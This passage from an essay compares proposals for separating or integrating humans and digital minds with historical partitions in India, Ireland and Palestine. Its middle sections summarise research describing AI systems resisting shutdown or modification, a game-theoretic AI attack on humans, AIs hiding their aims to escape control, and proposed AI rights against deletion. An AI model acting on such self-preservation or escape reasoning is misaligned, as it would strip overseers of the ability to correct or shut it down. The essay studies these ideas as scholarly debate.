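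A sale has the advantage of the previous owner's consent, which all four historical partitions lacked. But an AI that bought a cavern in Nevada would still live under American law, and the authorities could tax or seize the property. The cavern would become a separate territory only if ownership turned into a right to govern. That prospect can frighten people well before it happens. Zionist organisations bought land in Palestine for decades before the Peel Commission proposed a Jewish state, and Arab leaders objected partly because the purchases might lead to such a state.

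The suggestion that AI industry move into space also assumes that machines and people want different places. Moisture, weather and mud are a nuisance for machines that build copies of themselves, and lifting minerals out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy. A machine already among the asteroids would therefore have little reason to come to Earth for metal. But gravity also gives a machine that starts on Earth a reason to stay. The idea has come up mainly in online discussion, where nobody has worked out what the move would cost or who would pay for it before the machines could support themselves.

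So far the AI industry has been moving towards places where people live. The Next Web's *AI's land rush is reaching Native American reservations* describes developers looking for data-centre sites on tribal land in the United States. The Seminole Nation reportedly voted unanimously for a permanent moratorium. Across the country, local groups blocked 75 projects worth $130 billion in a single quarter, while the federal energy regulator has been speeding up grid connections for data centres. These disputes involve companies and communities rather than digital minds, but they show how much the hardware depends on water and electricity that the neighbours also need.

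### Dividing wealth instead of land

The best-known numerical proposal for sharing the future does not give humans and digital minds separate territories. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask how to treat digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might be cheap to run, quick to copy and able to think thousands of times faster than a person. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

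Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, or giving 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. To a utilitarian, the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If they increased total wealth a millionfold, for example, humanity's 0.01 per cent would be worth a hundred times everything humans own today. The compromise therefore appeals to anyone unsure which moral theory is right or which side will end up stronger.

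Unlike a share of resources, a territory gives its inhabitants authority over a place, however much the place produces. Under the 99.99 per cent split, humans might own part of the world's companies and computers and go on living in the same cities as digital minds, under the same laws. A territory can also be far smaller. The sanctuary would be one star system in a septillion, whereas 0.01 per cent would be a hundred quintillion systems. Humans in the sanctuary would be much poorer than under Shulman and Bostrom's split, but they wouldn't depend on a shared system of property that somebody else could change.

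Shulman and Bostrom warn that if a government paid every citizen, human or digital, the same basic income, the payment would fall as the digital population multiplied. It would approach what a digital mind needs to survive, which is probably much less than a human needs. In a democracy, digital minds could also copy themselves into an overwhelming majority and vote to change who owns what. Preventing this would require either unequal treatment or limits on reproduction. One possibility is to make anyone who creates copies share a vote with them.

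"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" says the greater challenge is keeping a bargain between humans and digital minds. This is a commitment problem, because a side that agrees to the bargain now could break it later. The paper tentatively suggests creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the bargain and will design their successors to want the same. It also raises the question of whether it is right to shape a mind's preferences so that it consents.

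Separate states would avoid the voting problem, because each population would vote only in its own. Shulman and Bostrom observe that governments already help their own citizens before needier foreigners, but they warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups. They also ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and that question would remain if the discrimination took place at a border.

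### The case for sharing one society

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed argument for integration in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability that can plan strategically and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners' goals. Under present law, the company that made such a system owns it and can switch it off. The company has good reason to, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this, and it has a reason to resist because it can't achieve its goals once somebody deletes or changes it. Its resistance gives the company, and eventually the government, a reason to act faster.

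This is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. An AI that expects humans to stay peaceful gets 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If it expects them to attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better in either case, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by staying peaceful.

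Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help much, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Humans couldn't prove they would respect it as AI grew more capable, and such a right makes one side safer only at the other's expense. A contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

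Salib and Goldstein propose small bargains instead. An AI might provide a cancer treatment in return for computing time for its own purposes. To allow such bargains, the law would let AIs enter contracts, own what they earn, and sue anyone who wrongfully damages their property. Each exchange would leave both sides slightly better off, and over many years billions of exchanges would be worth more than anything either side could gain by attacking. They suggest the same mechanism may explain why countries that trade heavily fight less, and why countries that respect minorities' economic rights tend to have less internal conflict.

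In the invented example, suppose that trade adds 5 to the value of peace. Peace is now worth 8, while a surprise attack still brings only 4 because the attacker loses the trade. Neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, which brings it 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore doesn't remove the fear of being attacked, and in Posen's account that fear alone can start a war. In the Punjab, Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs had traded with one another for generations before the violence of 1947.

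The argument also requires that humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans may, even if AI becomes better at every job. An AI's time might be so valuable that it would rather pay a person to do simpler work than do it itself, much as a surgeon who types quickly still employs a secretary. They accept that an AI strong enough to defeat humanity without risk might need nothing from humans, and they don't claim that rights would prevent every conflict.

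Trade may not require a single society. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein liken the rights they propose to those of corporations and nation-states, and nation-states routinely trade across borders. Their argument therefore conflicts more with the near-total economic separation in *Economic Topology* than with a border itself. The advantage of a shared society is that it already has courts to enforce small bargains, while two sovereign territories would have to create a court that both were willing to obey.

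*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a greedy superintelligence that is too strong for humans to punish and can either trade with them or steal from them. If several superintelligences compete and people can move between them, each has a reason to limit its theft, because people who lose everything will leave and take their future output with them. If people can't leave, the superintelligence still takes only part of what they produce, because they can threaten to produce no more than they need to survive. Both results assume that superintelligences want human output. If the model is right, several territories with open borders would protect people better than one closed sanctuary next to a single superintelligence.

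### A social contract with digital minds

In her November paper *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) goes further than private contracts. She sees three options for humanity. It could freeze the development of advanced AI, which she thinks rival governments would never enforce. It could rely on controlling AI, which she thinks teaches capable systems to hide their aims until they can escape. Or it could make what she calls a Synthetic Social Contract, under which humans and AIs live in one legal order and both have rights and duties.

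The contract would give AIs legal personhood with at least two rights. Deleting a digital agent would be a crime, and each agent would own its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes and be legally responsible for their actions. Governments would judge them by their behaviour, as they judge people, and would stop trying to police their internal states. Sekatskaya wants rights to expand gradually as each side proves trustworthy. She leaves open which systems would qualify, and how to count agents that can copy themselves.

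She also gives several reasons why a superintelligence would stay loyal once it had secured its rights. It might have come to share human values. It would depend on people to run power grids and supply chains, and a war would put those at risk. There would also be many AIs, each with an interest in stopping any other from seizing control.

The argument that AIs depend on humans weakens over time, as she partly admits when she says that advanced AI might eventually automate physical work. She argues that humans can't keep control of systems that outthink them, and a contract that relied on human strength would fail for the same reason. The point about rival AIs is stronger because it doesn't rely on human strength, but the AIs that enforce the peace would have to keep protecting humans, and nobody can yet guarantee that.

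*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (April 2026) draws on ecology to reach a similar position. It treats the relationship as conditional mutualism, in which each side benefits from the other and institutions govern the exchange to keep it stable. It models supply and demand between humans and AI on physical, psychological and social levels. The principles it derives include limits on AI autonomy, decisions that people can reverse and institutions that people can challenge. These would leave AI considerably less independent than Sekatskaya wants, though both proposals would keep the two populations closely connected.

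### Where the law stands in late 2026

Current law provides for neither separation nor integration. AI systems are property, and Salib and Goldstein explain that any contract between a person and an AI is unenforceable at best. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that explicitly deny AI legal personhood. No government is known to have proposed a territory for digital minds.

Academic opinion is divided on whether the law should change. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes two reasons legal systems have had for recognising non-human persons. One is practical, since a corporation is easier to deal with and hold to account if it is a legal person. The other is that some beings may deserve recognition because of their moral worth and autonomy. Chesterman concludes that neither reason is yet sufficient for recognising AI.

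A digital mind might still get some of the benefits of personhood through a company. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, part of a LessWrong series, points out that a corporation is a legal person with no will of its own, so whoever controls it can act through it. However, some American states require company directors to be natural persons, meaning humans. There, the digital mind would need a human willing to sit on the board, just as Reser's land purchases might depend on human representatives. That human could change their mind, and the digital mind would have no standing to sue.

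## Drawing a border through mixed populations

Most proposals for separate human and digital territories put the border where hardly anyone lives, such as around empty land or at the edge of the solar system. The borders drawn in twentieth-century partitions ran through farms, towns and canal systems that both communities used. Britain usually set up a boundary commission to hear evidence and decide where the new border should run. Historians have blamed the results, with good reason, on haste, political pressure and vague instructions, but even an expert and unhurried commission might have found that no fair line existed.

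British ministers came close to that conclusion about India in May 1946, fifteen months before partition. Three members of the cabinet had gone there to negotiate a constitution, and they considered two versions of Pakistan. The larger consisted of the six whole provinces the Muslim League claimed. According to their statement in Hansard (1946), the record of Parliament's debates, Muslims made up 62 per cent of the population in the north-western provinces but less than 52 per cent in the north-eastern ones. Another 20 million Muslims lived elsewhere in British India.

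The smaller version of Pakistan contained only the areas with Muslim majorities. It would have excluded Calcutta, where Muslims were less than a quarter of the population, and its border would have left large numbers of Sikhs on each side. The ministers rejected both versions. They said that every argument for taking Muslim areas out of India also applied to taking non-Muslim areas out of Pakistan.

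The argument for partition applies at any scale. If a province may leave a country, a district may ask to leave the province, and a village may ask to leave the district. Somebody has to decide where this stops, and that decision largely determines the border. Britain stopped at the district when it asked two provincial legislatures to vote on partition in June 1947. The result was close to the smaller Pakistan that British ministers had rejected.

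### The choices behind every line

According to O'Leary, any commission must choose the units in which to count people, find out what the people in each unit want, and decide how much their wishes weigh against railways, rivers, holy places and defence.

In Ireland, the balance between Protestants and Catholics depended on which units were used to draw the border. The nine counties of historic Ulster had fairly balanced numbers of each, so neither group could easily have dominated the other. A four-county territory would have had a Protestant majority in every county. Parliament chose six counties, adding Tyrone and Fermanagh, which had Catholic majorities. Unionists in the three excluded counties complained that every reason for leaving them out applied equally to Tyrone, Fermanagh and Derry city. The Free State later wanted a vote in each Poor Law district, a smaller unit that administered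 relief for the poor, everywhere except Belfast and County Antrim. Meanwhile, unionists redrew local-government boundaries to make the areas along the border appear unionist.

In a plebiscite, people say directly what they want, but somebody still has to decide who may vote and how large a majority is enough. A census is quicker to use, but it records religion, not political preference. Britain's plan of 3 June 1947 treated the 1941 census as authoritative for sorting districts by their majority (Hansard 1947). Congress later argued that the census was unreliable in the Punjab, so other considerations should count for more. The Muslim League defended the figures and wanted the boundary commission to consider almost nothing else.

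The plan also sorted everyone into Muslims and non-Muslims, which worked badly for the smaller communities. The Punjab's few Christians counted as non-Muslims, yet Ahmed (2014), in *Did S P Singha's vote win Punjab for Pakistan in 1947?*, finds that three Christian legislators voted with the Muslims to keep the province whole. Their leader, S. P. Singha, told the boundary commission that if the province had to be divided, his community would rather be in Pakistan. A rival Christian group asked to be in India.

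### Voting on a border nobody had seen

The June plan used the same two-section vote in Bengal as in the Punjab, so a simple majority in either section could divide the province. The Punjab figures below come from Ahmed, and the Bengal figures from the West Bengal Legislative Assembly's *Bengal Legislative Assembly Proceedings on Partition of Bengal* (2002).

| Members voting | For partition | Against |
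|---|---|---|
| Punjab, Muslim-majority districts | 27 | 69 |
| Punjab, other districts | 50 | 22 |
| **Punjab, total** | **77** | **91** |
| Bengal, Muslim-majority districts | 35 | 106 |
| Bengal, other districts | 58 | 21 |
| **Bengal, total** | **93** | **127** |

O'Leary's paper lists 121 members as opposing partition in the Punjab, because it gives 99 opponents in the Muslim-majority section instead of 69. That total can't be right, because it would mean 198 votes in a legislature that had 175 members, according to the Provincial Assembly of the Punjab's *Punjab Legislative Assembly 1946*.

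The rule allowed a small minority of legislators to divide a province. In the eastern section of the Punjab, 72 members voted, so a majority of 37 could have divided the province, though they were only a little over a fifth of all the members who voted there and in the western section. In Bengal, 40 out of 220 would have been enough.

Counting the votes of each half of a province separately seems less strange when compared with a single count. On the same days, each legislature also voted in joint session on which new state's constitutional assembly to join if the province stayed whole. The Evening Star's *Punjab Assembly Votes in Favour of Partition* (1947) reports that the Punjab chose Pakistan's by 91 to 77. Bengal made the same choice by 126 to 90. A Hindu or Sikh member from the eastern Punjab was therefore choosing between partition and living in Pakistan. A single count would have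 let western members take the eastern districts into Pakistan, while separate counts let eastern members divide the province against the west's wishes. No voting rule could have satisfied both groups, because they disagreed about which people formed the electorate.

The legislators also represented the public imperfectly. Muslims made up 55 per cent of Bengal's people but held only 48 per cent of the seats. The ministers of 1946 had accepted that an election by all adults would be the most satisfactory basis for a new constitution, but thought it would take too long.

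Members also didn't know exactly where the border would run when they voted. In a broadcast preserved by Learning on Screen, Mountbatten warned that the final line would almost certainly differ from the provisional one. Chatterji (1999) points out in *The Fashioning of a Frontier* that members from western Bengal voted for partition without being sure that their own constituencies would be in West Bengal. Nobody knows whether seeing the final map would have changed their votes.

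### Radcliffe's five weeks

Jinnah wanted three outsiders recommended by the United Nations to draw the border. Lord Listowel, the British minister responsible for India, worried that the Soviet Union and its allies might cause difficulties and that asking for help would make Britain look incapable. Nehru thought the United Nations would take too long. He proposed that each party nominate two judges to serve under an independent chairman, and Chatterji shows that Mountbatten accepted his proposal word for word.

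Mountbatten also gave the boundary commissions instructions that came from Nehru. The commissions were to find the "contiguous majority areas" of Muslims and non-Muslims, meaning adjoining areas where each group was the majority, and to take account of "other factors", which nobody defined. Nehru believed a makeshift border would do for the transfer of power, since the two new states could later adjust it between themselves after consulting the people who lived there.

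Cyril Radcliffe, who chaired both boundary commissions, had never been to India, and the parties took his ignorance as a sign of impartiality. According to *The 1947 Partition* (Chester, 2002), he arrived on 8 July and apparently learned only then that he had to finish by 15 August. He protested, but Mountbatten, Nehru and Jinnah all insisted on the deadline. The commissions' judges knew the law but not how to draw a boundary, and Radcliffe had no geographer to advise him. At hearings in Lahore, which the Encyclopaedia of Sikhism dates to 21–31 July, Sikh representatives asked the commission to count their religious places among the other factors. The two League judges and the two Congress judges could not agree on a line in either province, so Radcliffe made the hardest decisions himself.

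Radcliffe followed existing district and village boundaries where he could. Lahore went to Pakistan, and Amritsar, the Sikhs' holiest city, went to India. The Sikh shrine of Nankana Sahib fell on the Pakistani side, as Papers Past's *Boundaries Announced* reported at the time.

Radcliffe wrote that keeping railways and water systems intact should in places outweigh the claims of local majorities. Engineers had built the Punjab's canals as a single system, and Chester thinks no possible line would have let two states run them separately. Radcliffe hoped the two governments would agree to joint control, but within months Indian and Pakistani soldiers fought over one of the headworks, which control how much river water enters a canal. The governments agreed on how to share the rivers only in 1960, in a treaty that India suspended in April 2025.

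In Bengal, too, Radcliffe sometimes put economic ties ahead of religion. He gave the Chittagong Hill Tracts to Pakistan, although only 3 per cent of the population was Muslim. Mountbatten attributed this to the area's trade with the neighbouring district of Chittagong. Muslim-majority Murshidabad and most of Nadia went to India, Kaushik notes in India's *Tribune*. Rivers there fed the port of Calcutta, which Radcliffe wanted to protect. Khulna, which DailyO lists as a Hindu-majority district, went to Pakistan.

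Radcliffe's instructions were so loose that any decision could look like favouritism. Gurdaspur, in the northern Punjab, had a Muslim majority of about 51 per cent, but Radcliffe gave most of it to India. Pakistani critics concluded that he wanted to give India a road to Kashmir. Chester points out that no all-weather road ran that way in 1947 and that India had to fly its troops in when fighting began in Kashmir later that year.

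The evidence of interference is stronger for Ferozepore, an area with important canal headworks. On 8 August Mountbatten's private secretary sent the Punjab's governor a draft that put the area in Pakistan, but the final award gave it to India. Radcliffe's secretary, Christopher Beaumont, later said that Mountbatten had persuaded Radcliffe to change the line. Radcliffe destroyed his papers, so historians may never know for certain. Chester thinks Mountbatten may well have influenced the award and would not find this surprising, because Radcliffe was in effect a lawyer working for a client.

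Mountbatten also advised Radcliffe to compensate each side for losses on one border with gains on the other. Radcliffe said he ignored this advice. According to Chatterji, however, both parties argued their cases assuming he would follow it, and this affected where both borders ran.

Radcliffe submitted his award on 12 August. Mountbatten showed it to the Indian and Pakistani leaders on the 16th and published it on the 17th, two days after independence. In public he said he didn't want to spoil the celebrations, but Chester found from the minutes of Mountbatten's staff meeting that he mainly wanted to keep Britain from looking responsible for the coming disorder. The Punjab's governor had begged for advance notice, writing that "even a few hours would be better than none". For two days, people near the line did not know which country they lived in. According to Geographic Insights, Pakistani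 flags went up in Murshidabad, Nadia and Malda, three Bengal districts that Radcliffe had put wholly or partly in India.

Chester argues that a longer and more open process might have reduced the killing that followed. She is much less critical of the line itself, because Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs lived too closely together in the Punjab for any border to separate them neatly. A better process could have given people time to prepare, but any line that put most of them on the side they wanted would still have left millions of others on the wrong one.

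### How much the border changed in Bengal

Population figures for Bengal, which O'Leary takes from Chatterji, show roughly how far a border alone can separate two groups. West Bengal had 21.19 million people, including about 6.1 million Muslims (29 per cent). East Bengal had 39.11 million, including about 11.4 million Hindus (29.1 per cent). These residual minorities, people who remained in the other group's state, totalled about 17.5 million.

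Undivided Bengal had 60.3 million people, of whom about 26.5 million, or 44 per cent, belonged to the Hindu minority. Partition moved about 15 million Hindus in the west into a majority without their leaving home, while 6.1 million Muslims there became a minority. The 11.4 million Hindus in the east remained a minority, and their share of the population around them fell from 44 to 29 per cent. In total, about 17.5 million people were in a minority after partition, roughly two-thirds as many as before.

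The result depends on what partition is compared with. If all of Bengal had stayed in a united India, its roughly 34 million Muslims would have been part of a national minority. Compared with that outcome, partition reduced the number of people in a minority by about half. The comparison with an undivided Bengal in Pakistan better fits the choice legislators faced in June 1947, since their joint session had voted to take the whole province into Pakistan. Both calculations use religion as a proxy for what people wanted and leave out later migration.

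Bengal's border came close to meeting Lijphart's conditions on land and uniformity. O'Leary says one could equally conclude that Radcliffe had made two large Northern Irelands. Drawing the border village by village might have reduced the minorities further, but only by scattering pieces of each state inside the other. Older princely boundaries had already produced such enclaves in northern Bengal. India and Bangladesh exchanged 162 of them in 2015, after the inhabitants had lived for decades with little access to schools, police or courts.

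### A slower commission in Ireland

The Irish Boundary Commission had more time than India's but did not move the border, which suggests that haste was not the main problem in India. The Irish commission sat from November 1924 to July 1925, considered 130 submissions and examined 585 witnesses, according to Irish Political Review's *The Boundary Commission 1924-25* (2026).

The Irish Boundary Commission's difficulties began with its terms of reference. In November 1921 David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, offered Arthur Griffith, who led the Irish negotiators, a commission that would follow the wishes of the population as closely as possible. The final treaty added that those wishes would count only as far as economic and geographic conditions allowed. Other nationalist leaders had wanted local plebiscites, but Griffith accepted Lloyd George's assurance that a commission was much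 the same thing. Griffith expected the Free State to gain land. Lloyd George was careful not to contradict him, but told the British cabinet that Northern Ireland might gain some.

Britain appointed the chairman of the Irish Boundary Commission, the South African judge Richard Feetham, who held the deciding vote between one member for each part of Ireland. Feetham decided that Northern Ireland must remain recognisably the same province after any changes, which made even strong local claims hard to satisfy. He reasoned that if he transferred Tyrone, as its majority wanted, geography and trade would oblige him to transfer Derry city and much of County Londonderry too. He considered that too large a change, so most of Tyrone had to stay. Derry and Newry had Catholic majorities and lay on the border, but he kept them in Northern Ireland because of their economic ties to it. In south Down, he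 counted an unfinished reservoir for Belfast as a reason to leave the border unchanged.

According to History Ireland's *The Boundary Commission*, the commission's draft award would have transferred 31,319 people to the Free State, 27,843 of them Catholic, and 7,594 people to Northern Ireland, 4,830 of them not Catholic. About 84 per cent of the people affected would therefore have ended up in the state their religion suggests they preferred. But Northern Ireland would have lost a net total of only about 25,000 of its roughly 420,000 Catholics, or about 6 per cent.

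On 7 November 1925 the *Morning Post*, a Conservative newspaper in London, published a map of the Irish Boundary Commission's proposed changes to the border. The map gave part of east Donegal to Northern Ireland. It had not occurred to the Free State government that it might lose land, according to *Ronan McGreevy on the most damaging leak in Irish history* (McGreevy, 2025). The Free State's commissioner, Eoin MacNeill, resigned. In talks recorded in *Documents on Irish Foreign Policy*, the Free State minister Kevin O'Higgins complained that the commission had followed the line of least resistance instead of the wishes of the inhabitants.

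On 3 December the three governments agreed to keep the existing border, and the Free State obtained relief from its share of Britain's public debt. According to History Ireland, the British persuaded the commissioners to suppress their report, which was not published until 1969. The six-county line of 1920 therefore remained, although Lloyd George had privately recognised that it was hard to justify. Both Irish governments had by then administered their territory for several years, so any change looked like a loss to one of them, and the provisional line became permanent largely because it was already there.

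### More land or a smaller minority in Palestine

Jews were a minority in most districts of Palestine, so planners could give a Jewish state more land only by including more Arabs. The Peel Commission's plan of 1937 put Galilee and most of the coastal plain in the Jewish state and joined most of the rest to Transjordan. The plan depended on moving people. Dubnov and Robson estimate that about 300,000 Arabs would have had to leave the Jewish state, and about 1,250 Jews would have had to move the other way.

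Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued against the plan in cabinet that December, saying that Britain would have to impose partition by force for the benefit of a minority. The government then declined to commit to compulsory transfers and sent a new commission under Sir John Woodhead in 1938 to look for a workable border.

The Woodhead Commission counted about 295,000 Arabs and 305,000 Jews inside Peel's proposed Jewish state. It examined a version without Galilee, then a much smaller one on part of the coastal plain, with about 226,000 Jews and 54,000 Arabs. The smallest version cut the Arab share from 49 to 19 per cent, but left about two-fifths of the country's Jews outside it. The commission also doubted that the Arab state could pay for itself, because the Jewish areas produced so much of the tax revenue. Its four members could not agree on a plan, and in November 1938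 the government declared partition impracticable.

In 1947 a United Nations committee proposed a far larger Jewish state, which included most of the Negev desert and left room for immigrants. The committee estimated its population at 498,000 Jews and 407,000 Arabs, so 45 per cent would have been Arab. It listed about 90,000 Bedouin separately, and including them would have made the two populations almost equal. The General Assembly later moved the Arab city of Jaffa into the Arab state, which somewhat lowered the Arab share in the Jewish state. The plan relied on legal guarantees for minorities and an economic union between the two states, and it included no compulsory transfers.

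The proposed Arab state would have had only about 10,000 Jews among 735,000 people, so nearly all the people left as a minority in the other group's state would have been Arabs. Palestinian Arab leaders rejected partition in principle, but they could also object to this border using the partitionists' own reasoning. Jews were about a third of the population of undivided Palestine, and the plan would have protected them from minority status by creating a state in which Arabs were a proportionally larger minority.

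## Whether the prospect of partition causes violence

Fighting began in Palestine the day after the United Nations voted to divide it. Critics of partition regard this timing as typical. They argue that once people expect a border, each community has a reason to drive out its neighbours and secure as much land as it can. Supporters reply that the killing usually began before anyone had agreed on a border, and that governments divided the country because of the killing.

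Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a prospect of partition. A party may demand a border years before any government proposes one, and a parliament may pass a partition law long before the final line is settled. The table shows what stage the border had reached at each of the main outbreaks of violence. The death estimates for India come from Pardesi and Ganguly's *Violent Punjab, Quiescent Bengal, and the Partition of India* (2015), and those for Ireland and Palestine come from O'Leary.

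| Outbreak | Stage the border had reached | Who governed | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta, August 1946 | The Muslim League demanded Pakistan; Britain had rejected it in May | An elected League ministry under a British governor | 5,000–10,000 |
| Rawalpindi area, March 1947 | Britain had promised to leave; no agreement on partition | A British governor, after the provincial government fell | 8,000 |
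| Punjab, from August 1947 | Partition agreed in June; line published on 17 August | India and Pakistan, each in its own half | 180,000–500,000 |
| Northern Ireland, 1920–22 | In a bill from February 1920; open to revision from December 1921 | Britain, then increasingly the new Belfast government | 232–544 |
| Palestine, 1947–49 | On a United Nations map that nobody enforced | Britain until May 1948 | About 6,000 Jews and over 10,000 Arabs |

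### Calcutta in August 1946

After the Muslim League withdrew from Britain's plan for a federation, Jinnah called for "direct action" to win Pakistan. On 16 August 1946 Muslim gangs in Calcutta attacked Hindus. Hindu groups, some of which had already been training, fought back just as brutally. Muslim peasants then attacked Hindu landlords in eastern Bengal, and in October Hindu mobs turned on the Muslim minority in Bihar. Close to 20,000 people died across northern India in the following months.

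No government had agreed to a border by August 1946, so supporters of partition can treat that month's killings as a reason for it. Critics can equally treat them as an effect of the prospect of partition, because one party was already demanding a border. The political scientist Paul Brass (2003), in *The partition of India and retributive genocide in the Punjab, 1946–47*, argues that politicians used violence to bargain. Calcutta had serious riots in November 1945 and February 1946, shortly before provincial elections, and such riots pushed Hindu and Muslim voters towards opposing parties. He thinks the August killings, and later ones that imitated them, did more than anything else to make Congress and Britain accept partition.

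If Brass is right, the violence came first. But the violence is weak evidence that Hindus and Muslims could not share a state, because some of the people who encouraged it wanted others to reach that conclusion. Historians disagree about whether Jinnah was one of them. Brass is certain Jinnah knew "direct action" would mean violence, whereas Ayesha Jalal has argued that he may not have intended any.

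A comparison with Sindh suggests that much depended on the provincial government. The League governed both Sindh and Bengal, and its demand for Pakistan applied to both. Sindh's ministers declared no public holiday on 16 August, and the day passed there without disturbances. Bengal's premier, Huseyn Suhrawardy, declared a holiday and held back the police. By law the British governor couldn't call in the army until the ministry asked for it, and Pardesi and Ganguly say that Suhrawardy waited 24 hours to ask. The same demand for a border didn't lead to the same violence everywhere, though Sindh's much larger Muslim majority may also explain some of the difference.

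### The Punjab from March to September 1947

On 20 February 1947 Britain announced that it would leave India by June 1948. The Punjab's coalition government, which excluded the Muslim League, fell in early March after weeks of League protests. Tara Singh, who led the main Sikh party, the Akali Dal, drew his ceremonial dagger in public and shouted "Death to Pakistan". Muslim gangs attacked Hindus and Sikhs in Lahore, Multan and the villages around Rawalpindi, where the violence was worst. After these massacres Sikh leaders and Congress demanded that Britain divide the Punjab.

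This sequence supports the case for partition. The people who carried out the Rawalpindi massacres also had little to gain from influencing a border, since the district was so heavily Muslim that any plausible line would have left it in Pakistan. The immediate dispute was over who would govern the whole Punjab. That struggle to control an undivided province had already led to thousands of deaths, which weakens O'Leary's argument, at least for the Punjab, that transferring power to one successor government would have caused less alarm.

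The evidence from after June, when the leaders agreed on partition, begins to favour the critics. Sikhs lived throughout the central Punjab but were not a majority in any district, so every possible border would divide them. On 10 and 11 July Sikh leaders told the province's governor, Evan Jenkins, that the two halves must exchange populations. Otherwise, they said, Sikhs would massacre Muslims in the east to make room for Sikhs from the west, and would begin in earnest immediately after the transfer of power. Tara Singh confirmed this when Brass interviewed him twenty years later: "We took the decision to turn the Muslims out."

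Pardesi and Ganguly think Brass blames the Sikhs too much. Muslim and Hindu organisations were also preparing for a fight, and the historian Robin Jeffrey has argued that at the start of August the plan to clear the eastern Punjab was still more wishful thinking than strategy. Jenkins believed that the Sikh leaders' propaganda encouraged raids on villages but did not direct each one. These are good reasons to doubt how much the leaders controlled, but they matter less for motive, since Jenkins recorded the threat five weeks before the border existed. The leaders also cited Rawalpindi as a precedent, so both earlier violence and the expected border influenced them.

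The kind of violence changed as partition approached. In a memorandum of 4 August, Jenkins divided the previous five months into three phases:

- From 4 to 20 March, rioting spread from Lahore to other cities, followed by massacres in the countryside.
- From 21 March to 9 May there were mostly smaller incidents, apart from serious rioting and burning in Amritsar.
- From 10 May arsonists, bombers and knifemen were at work in Lahore and Amritsar, and armed bands began raiding villages in the central districts.

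Jenkins called the third phase a communal "war of succession" and noted that ordinary urban riots had almost ceased. Brass explains that rioters usually assume somebody will restore order afterwards. By the summer nobody in the Punjab assumed this, and the attackers were deciding which community would live in each place. Lahore and Amritsar were the cities most in dispute, which fits the critics' argument. But Hindus and Muslims also burned 140 villages in Gurgaon, near Delhi, where no likely border would have run.

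The great majority of the victims died after the British handed over power on 15 August. A report from just before independence gave an average of about 100 deaths a day. Even at that rate from early March onwards, the total by 15 August would have been about 16,000, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for the Punjab. Officials probably missed many deaths, but hardly enough to change this conclusion. The violence was worst in August and September, and people knew where the border ran from 17 August.

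A community might expel its neighbours to change where the border runs, or to decide who will live behind it. Critics sometimes combine these motives, but this timing helps to separate them. Hope of changing the border may explain some of the arson and raids before 17 August, but it can't explain much of the killing afterwards, except among people who still hoped for adjustments. The Sikh leaders' threat was about who would live behind the border, which is why they planned to act after the transfer of power. Many attackers had neither motive. Brass thinks most raiders used the conflict as cover for looting, abducting women and settling local quarrels.

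Kaufmann argues that so many people were killed because the authorities failed to protect refugees and sent them by train through a region at war. Gangs did stop trains and kill everyone of the other religion on board. But Sikh bands were already raiding Muslim villages around Amritsar and Lahore by 1 August, before most of the refugees had set out. Better protection could have saved many lives on the roads and railways, but most of those people had already been driven from their homes.

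### Why estimates of the dead differ

Nobody reliably counted the dead of 1947. Brass reports estimates from about 200,000 to 1.5 million for the subcontinent, and thinks the true figure was probably between 200,000 and 360,000. O'Leary says some writers put it as high as two million. Many police officers who had joined in the attacks or ignored them filed false reports. Witnesses gave round numbers, such as 4,000 dead in one village or small town and 3,500 at a railway station. Totals also depend on whether they include people who died later in refugee camps.

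Another method is to compare censuses. VoxDev's *Drawing the line* (2017) cites a calculation that 3.4 million members of the targeted minorities were missing from the 1951 census. This is far higher than any count of killings because it can include people who converted or crossed the border without being recorded, as well as those who died. Even the lowest figure is several times the number who died in 1946, so the argument about causes doesn't depend on which figure is right.

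### Why Bengal was calmer than the Punjab

Comparing Bengal with the Punjab is the best test of whether expecting a border is enough to cause mass killing. Britain divided both provinces under the same plan, left both on the same day and published both borders two days later. Bengal stayed relatively calm in 1947, which suggests that these conditions were not enough to cause mass killing, though they can look decisive in accounts of the Punjab alone.

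The number of people on the "wrong" side of the border doesn't explain the difference either. Chattha (2016) links the violence in the Punjab to a boundary award that left large groups of Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs on the wrong side, but Bengal's border left even more people in that position.

Brass argues that further violence in Bengal would have gained nobody anything. Once all parties accepted that Calcutta would go to India, he says, the rest of the line was fairly easy to draw, and no third community faced being split as the Sikhs did in the Punjab. His point about the Sikhs is persuasive, but his point about the line is less so. People in Khulna, Murshidabad and other districts were unsure which country they would be in, or guessed wrongly, yet no massacres on the Punjab's scale followed.

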